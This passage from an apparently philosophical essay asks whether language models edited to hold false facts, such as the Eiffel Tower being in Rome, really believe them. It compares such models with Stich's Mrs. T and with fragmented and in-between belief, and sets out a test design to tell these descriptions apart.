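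After synthetic document fine-tuning, a changed link is therefore weak evidence of a changed concept. For a fair comparison, a tester would have to give the unedited model the whole story, perhaps by putting the description used to generate the documents in its prompt, and see what it concludes if it supposes the story is true. An ordinary weight edit with ROME, by contrast, installs a single sentence with no story about how the Tower got to Rome, so nothing the model could have learned from the edit would justify a fall from 0.9 to 0.2.

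## Can an edited model be in a state with no definite content?

Someone with contradictory beliefs still has beliefs, and we can usually say what they are. But when an edited model answers "Rome", there may be nothing it takes to be true about where the Eiffel Tower is. People who lose their memories can end up in a similar state, and philosophers disagree about whether they still believe what they say.

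### Mrs. T and President McKinley

Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs. T, a woman who had worked for his family. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. A few weeks before her death, she still answered "McKinley was assassinated" when asked what had happened to him. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether people die of it. She no longer remembered what dying is, and couldn't say whether she had died herself.

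Stich asked people whether Mrs. T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly everyone said no. According to the argument, a person needs some idea of what an assassination is and some grasp of the difference between life and death to believe this. Mrs. T had neither, so she lacked the belief even though she reliably produced the sentence.

Stich used the case against a theory that treats beliefs as sentences stored in the head and identifies each one by how it would interact with others. Suppose Mrs. T's illness only erased stored sentences and left her reasoning intact. Her sentence about McKinley could still combine with others as it did before. If someone restored "assassinated people are dead", she would conclude that McKinley is dead. The theory therefore implies that she still believes McKinley was assassinated. If Stich's informants are right, the theory is wrong, and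 having a belief also depends on which other beliefs a person actually has.

A defender of the theory can accept that Mrs. T has the belief and say that she has lost the other beliefs she would combine it with. Stich admits that intuitions alone rarely refute a theory, and that people's intuitions about belief depend on how one frames the question.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted to keep the meaning of a thought independent of the thinker's other beliefs. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, discuss his view that someone with crazy theories, for instance that protons are alive, can still have the concept of a proton. Fodor requires only that something, perhaps a chain of false beliefs, reliably links protons to the person's thought. Jones and colleagues reply with a story about islanders who find a working proton detector after a shipwreck. A priest declares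 that its red light signals the presence of a god called Jaf, so protons now reliably make the islanders think of Jaf. Fodor's theory seems to imply that "Jaf" has come to mean "proton", which is hard to accept. It is also unclear whether his view would give Mrs. T the concept of assassination. She has no crazy theory about it but has lost what she knew, and she presumably couldn't recognise an assassination if she saw one.

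One could also argue that Mrs. T's words still refer to McKinley and to assassination because of how her community uses them, just as Luke, the logic student who had read one false sentence about Peano, still referred to Peano. Her sentence would then be true. But people can utter a true sentence without believing what it expresses, for example when they read aloud from a language they don't know.

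The most persuasive reply is that cases like this come in degrees. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) describes a child who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We might well say she believes it if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but we might not if we want to know what she thinks happened. Jones and colleagues defend a similarly mild holism, in which only substantial differences in surrounding beliefs change what someone believes. They compare this to tracing the ancestors of echidnas back in time. The animals become less and less like echidnas, but there is no generation at which they stop being echidnas. Mrs. T is so far along such a scale that it still seems right to say she definitely lacks the belief.

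### Why an edited model is a different case

Mrs. T has lost the beliefs she would need to draw conclusions from her sentence. A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome can usually still report that Rome is in Italy and that the Louvre is in Paris. It instead fails to combine these facts with the edited one, or gives other answers that conflict with it.

The theory that Stich attacked therefore has opposite implications for the two cases. Mrs. T's sentence would lead to the right conclusions if she had the other relevant beliefs. The edited model already has "Rome is in Italy" and often still fails to conclude that the Tower is in Italy, so its sentence doesn't do what the same sentence does in us. By Stich's standard, the model is a better candidate for having the belief than Mrs. T, because most of its surrounding beliefs match ours. A belief seems to need both suitable surrounding beliefs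 and some interaction with them, though we can't demand much interaction from a model, since unedited models often fail to combine their own facts.

Some edits do leave a model closer to Mrs. T's condition. ROME can disrupt most of what a model knew about a popular subject. Many of the wrong answers Cohen and colleagues examined were something like "unknown" or "a mystery", which resembles Mrs. T's replies that she didn't remember. The resemblance may be superficial, since a model can produce such phrases without having lost anything. LLaMA provides an even closer parallel, because after some definition edits it rejected both the old and the new instances of a word. If the model no longer connects "publisher" with either companies or skyscrapers, the word is to the model much as "assassinated" was to Mrs. T.

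It isn't obvious what it would mean for such a state to have no definite content. Stich thinks that asking for "the content" of Mrs. T's belief makes no sense until someone defines the term. People describe a belief using a sentence of their own, and sometimes no sentence fits. Future scientists, for example, may have perfectly good beliefs that nobody can state in present-day English. Stich adds in *Reply to Egan* that such descriptions are vague and depend on context and on how similar the believer's views are to the describer's. A model could therefore seem to lack content just because it is unlike us.

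A stricter definition avoids this problem. The model's state has no definite content if no claim about the Tower, in our words or in any others, predicts the model's answers better than a bare list of those answers. Before concluding that a model is in such a state, we should consider less drastic descriptions.

### Two maps of the same town

One alternative is fragmentation, in which a person has several bodies of belief, each consistent, that guide behaviour in different situations. Elga and Rayo (2019) give an example in *Fragmentation and information access*, based on one by David Lewis. When Andy walks to Leicester Square, he treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west. When he goes there by train, he treats it as running north to south. He acts confidently both times, so he isn't unsure which way the road runs.

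Elga and Rayo argue that, to predict what people do, we have to specify both what information they have and when it is available to them. A telephone book lists the same names and numbers whether it's sorted by name or by number, but you can easily find out whose number is 545-3899 only if it's sorted by number. Their character Jack can answer at once when someone asks where his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives (apartment 23-H), but can't produce her name when someone asks who lives in 23-H. We wrongly predict that he can answer both questions if we say he believes she lives there, and neither if we say he doesn't.

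Jack's case helps explain edited models that can't answer an open question in reverse. They may have the new fact in a form they can use only to answer the forward question. The case helps less with yes-or-no versions of the reverse question, because Jack would presumably say "yes" if someone asked whether Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H.

To describe people like Andy and Jack, Elga and Rayo use an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with the information available in it. The early trials of ROME on the LessWrong forum suggest a table like this for an edited model:

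| Situation | Information that guides the answer |
|---|---|
| The prompt names the Eiffel Tower | The Tower is in Rome |
| The prompt is about Paris and doesn't name the Tower | The Tower is in Paris |

The table contains more information than the statement that the model believes both things. Elga and Rayo make this point with a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness does the reverse. Both witnesses have contradictory beliefs about the criminal's beard, but they will pick different men out of a line-up.

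Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, extend the idea to degrees of belief. They represent one mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to a kind of choice. If a model is nearly sure that something is in Rome but doubts that it is in Italy, its credences are incoherent together, but they might belong to separate functions that are each coherent.

Fragmentation can be useful. According to Elga and Rayo, the philosopher Andy Egan suggests that creatures like us may need it, because our senses produce beliefs immediately and are sometimes wrong. A mistake does less harm if it doesn't spread to our other beliefs. An edit also inserts a claim without evidence, so keeping the claim separate may protect the model's other answers, although nobody designed the model to do this.

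The description can easily become too flexible. Suppose the edited model answers "Rome" for the city, "France" for the country and "the Seine" for the nearest river. A table with a separate row for each question would fit these answers perfectly, but Elga and Rayo warn that a table with too many rows merely lists what someone is disposed to do and explains nothing. A good table should have few rows, each accounting for many answers. Finding the old answer somewhere in the weights also doesn't show that a model is fragmented. Access tables make no assumptions about internal mechanisms, so "The Tower is in Paris" belongs in the table only if it guides the model's answers in some range of situations.

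An edited model may also miss consequences for reasons unrelated to separate bodies of belief. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts fragmentation with another account of why people don't know everything that follows from their beliefs. A model that runs out of layers before it can use a fact has a processing problem, and calling its two facts separate fragments would add little. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers fragmentation a promising but crudely simplified account of such failures in people.

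### Definite content, but only half believed

Alternatively, it may be clear which claim is at issue, but there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model believes it. Schwitzgebel's *In Between* (2001) calls this in-between belief, a state in which it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they fail to believe it.

Schwitzgebel's account starts from the dispositions people associate with having a belief. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when they want a beer, infer that there is beer in the house, and be surprised if the fridge is empty. Someone has the belief if they have enough of these dispositions, and no single one is necessary or sufficient. Failing to show a disposition counts for less if something excuses it. For example, a host who keeps quiet about the beer to hide it from guests still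 believes that it is there.

Schwitzgebel's character Geraldine has a teenage son who smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his excuses. A credence of 0.6 wouldn't describe her well, because she is confident each time, in opposite directions. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argues against Schwitzgebel's general account, but says that cases like this seem to have no clear answer.

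There are at least three ways a model might "more or less" believe that the Tower is in Rome. It might be only moderately confident of it. It might have a belief with slightly different content, as the child did about the Pilgrims. Or it might have only some of the dispositions that go with the belief, as Geraldine does. Researchers who report that an edit "partly worked" could mean any of these. Jones and colleagues, following Fodor, warn against confusing moderate confidence with a slight difference in content.

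Schwitzgebel's account needs some adjustment before it can apply to a language model. Many of the dispositions in his clusters involve conscious experience, such as feeling surprise at the empty fridge, and we don't know whether models have any. We can leave these out and still ask how many of the other dispositions an edited model has. It names Rome, perhaps describes Roman sights nearby, and may still give France as the country. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel treats people who sincerely assert one thing and act on another as in-between cases. A model that asserts "Rome" but plans a trip to Paris would be similar.

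In-between belief is compatible with fragmentation. Geraldine's dispositions vary neatly with her situation, so one could describe her either way. Only the first description works when someone's dispositions follow no recognisable pattern, which Schwitzgebel thinks we would have to call insanity in extreme cases. His account allows us to say that such a person only partly matches a belief, but we couldn't fill in the rows of an access table for them.

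### Only a word on cue

Some critics of editing think that it only makes one output more likely after one kind of input, without changing what the model represents about the world. On their view, the edited model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome" the way Clara, the actor, says her line about publishers when she hears her cue.

On this view, the model needn't be in a contentless state. Clara has definite beliefs about publishers, and the line doesn't affect them. Likewise, the model may still believe that the Tower is in Paris, even though it outputs "Rome" for a few prompts without expressing a belief.

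Mrs. T differs from Clara in that nothing else in her behaviour shows what she thinks happened to McKinley. A tester has to use prompts other than the edited sentence to find out which of them an edited model resembles. The model resembles Clara if it answers those prompts with "France", "the Seine" and "near the Louvre", and Mrs. T if its answers indicate no particular place.

### Whose belief would it be?

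All these descriptions assume that the model has one set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues consider two reasons for doubting this. The first is that a model learns from text by many authors, so it may represent what each of them would write without holding any views itself. An edit that consists only of "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't specify which of these authors is supposed to have changed their mind. If different prompts lead the model to imitate different authors, the edit may affect some of them and not others.

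On the simulator view, the fragments would belong to different characters, so a contradiction between them would be no more irrational than a disagreement between two people in a novel. A tester could ask the same question and change only the supposed writer, for instance from a travel agent to a French schoolteacher. The simulator view would gain support if the answers varied with the writer, and lose some if they varied with the topic or task regardless of the writer.

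The second reason is that a model might be more like a database. If two records in a database conflict, the fault lies with whoever built it, and we wouldn't say that the database had failed to revise its beliefs. Its records can still have definite content because its users understand them in the usual way. On this view, the question of what the model believes doesn't arise, but its answer "Rome" can still be meaningful.

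Hase and colleagues point out that training on human feedback counts somewhat against both views, because it encourages models to be truthful and to avoid contradicting themselves. That argument applies only to models that had such training, and nobody knows how truthful or consistent it has made them. When an edit fails to generalise, the cause could therefore be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its tendency to reproduce its training text instead of maintaining a view of its own.

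### Four standards for a belief

If a model has beliefs of its own, we need a way to recognise them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They set four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. The decoded state should mostly mark true sentences as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. This standard applies to the marking system as a whole, so it doesn't rule out an edit that installs a falsehood. A tester first finds a system that gets ordinary facts right, and can then check whether it also marks "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true. Slocum and colleagues did this with their standard truth probe.

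Coherence is the standard that weight edits most clearly fail to meet. If a model marks a sentence as true, it should mark the negation as false, treat rewordings alike and handle combinations with "and" sensibly. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark because they describe the same situation. Models edited with AlphaEdit usually accepted "Paris is the capital of England" but not the equivalent "The capital of England is Paris". Herrmann and Levinstein connect this standard with the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that "beliefs" that don't cohere with any others wouldn't really be beliefs.

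The probe itself can also be at fault. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that one kind of probe fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences about common facts. A tester should therefore check that a probe classifies "The Louvre is not in Rome" correctly before attributing its result on "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" to the edit.

Uniformity requires a model to mark truth the same way across subjects. If a probe that works for cities, plants and numbers also classifies the edited sentence as true, that is better evidence of belief than a probe that works only on edited facts. But even unedited models may not meet this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark (2023) in which positive and negative statements about cities seemed to need different directions in the model's internal vectors.

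The last standard, use, is the most informative about an edit. It requires the model to rely on the mark in computing its output. An experimenter can test this by changing the mark from true to false. If the edited model recommends a flight to Rome because it represents the Tower as being there, the recommendation should change. If "Rome" comes from a separate signal that the edit created, the model should keep producing it. Reading the mark with a probe can't distinguish these two cases. The unusually strong signal that Holmov and colleagues found after ROME edits fits the second case, but they didn't test whether it bypasses the model's representation of truth.

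None of these standards concerns how the model reached its present state. Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to conclude that a model lacks beliefs just because those beliefs changed unreasonably when its weights changed. An edit could therefore break every rule for responding to evidence and still leave the model with a belief, provided that its answers are coherent enough afterwards.

### What would tell the descriptions apart?

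The descriptions predict different patterns of answers, and a tester could look for these without access to the weights. In this invented example, the tester asks the same three questions in a prompt about travel and in a prompt about history. For the model with no definite content, the table lists answers to three slightly different wordings of the same question.

| Question about the Tower | Fragmented, travel prompt | Fragmented, history prompt | Word on cue, either prompt | No definite content |
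|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, in the edited wording | Rome | Paris | Rome | Rome, Rome, Rome |
| Country | Italy | France | France | France, Spain, "unknown" |
| Nearest river | Tiber | Seine | Seine | Thames, Tiber, "a mystery" |

If the edited model is fragmented, the kind of prompt predicts its answers. If it only produces a word on cue, its answers depend on how close the question is to the edited wording. If its state has no definite content, neither the kind of prompt nor the closeness of the wording predicts its answers well.

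A real test would need more questions, because a flexible description can fit random answers fairly well. Suppose a tester asks ten questions in each of four kinds of prompt, and every answer fits either Rome or Paris. If the answers were random, picking the better-fitting city for each kind of prompt would still match about 25 of the 40 answers. The tester should therefore use five questions from each kind to choose its city, then check that choice on the other five. Random answers would then match only about 10 of the remaining 20, while a fragmented model's answers should match nearly all of them.

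The existing experiments didn't use this design, but some have relevant results. Models fine-tuned on definitions and categories usually learned to recite the new sentence but not to apply it, which fits the word-on-cue view best.

The same view fits ROME less well. Its edits usually carried over to paraphrases and also affected open-ended text about visiting the Tower. A defender could reply that the cue is the name, not the whole sentence. However, as the cue gets broader and the outputs more varied, the view becomes harder to distinguish from fragmentation. The fact that a model can sometimes reason in writing from the edited fact does not settle the matter either, because once the model has output "Rome" by rote, it can reason from that word as it would from any other text in its context.

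The best evidence for fragmentation comes from document training, where a model used the false law of gravity to solve problems but rejected it when criticising a text. Its answers seem to depend on the task. To confirm this, a tester would have to ask about several consequences of the law within each task and check whether the answers agree.

Cohen and colleagues found a mixture of wrong answers after ROME edits, but this does not show that any edited model lacked definite content, because the figures combine many different edits. One edited model might always give the old answer about its subject, another might always give "unknown", and a third might always give the same wrong name. Each would be stable, yet the totals would look the same as if every model's answers varied with the wording. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to ask about the same edited fact many times in different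 words. The unedited model should get the same questions, since some models answer paraphrases inconsistently even before editing.
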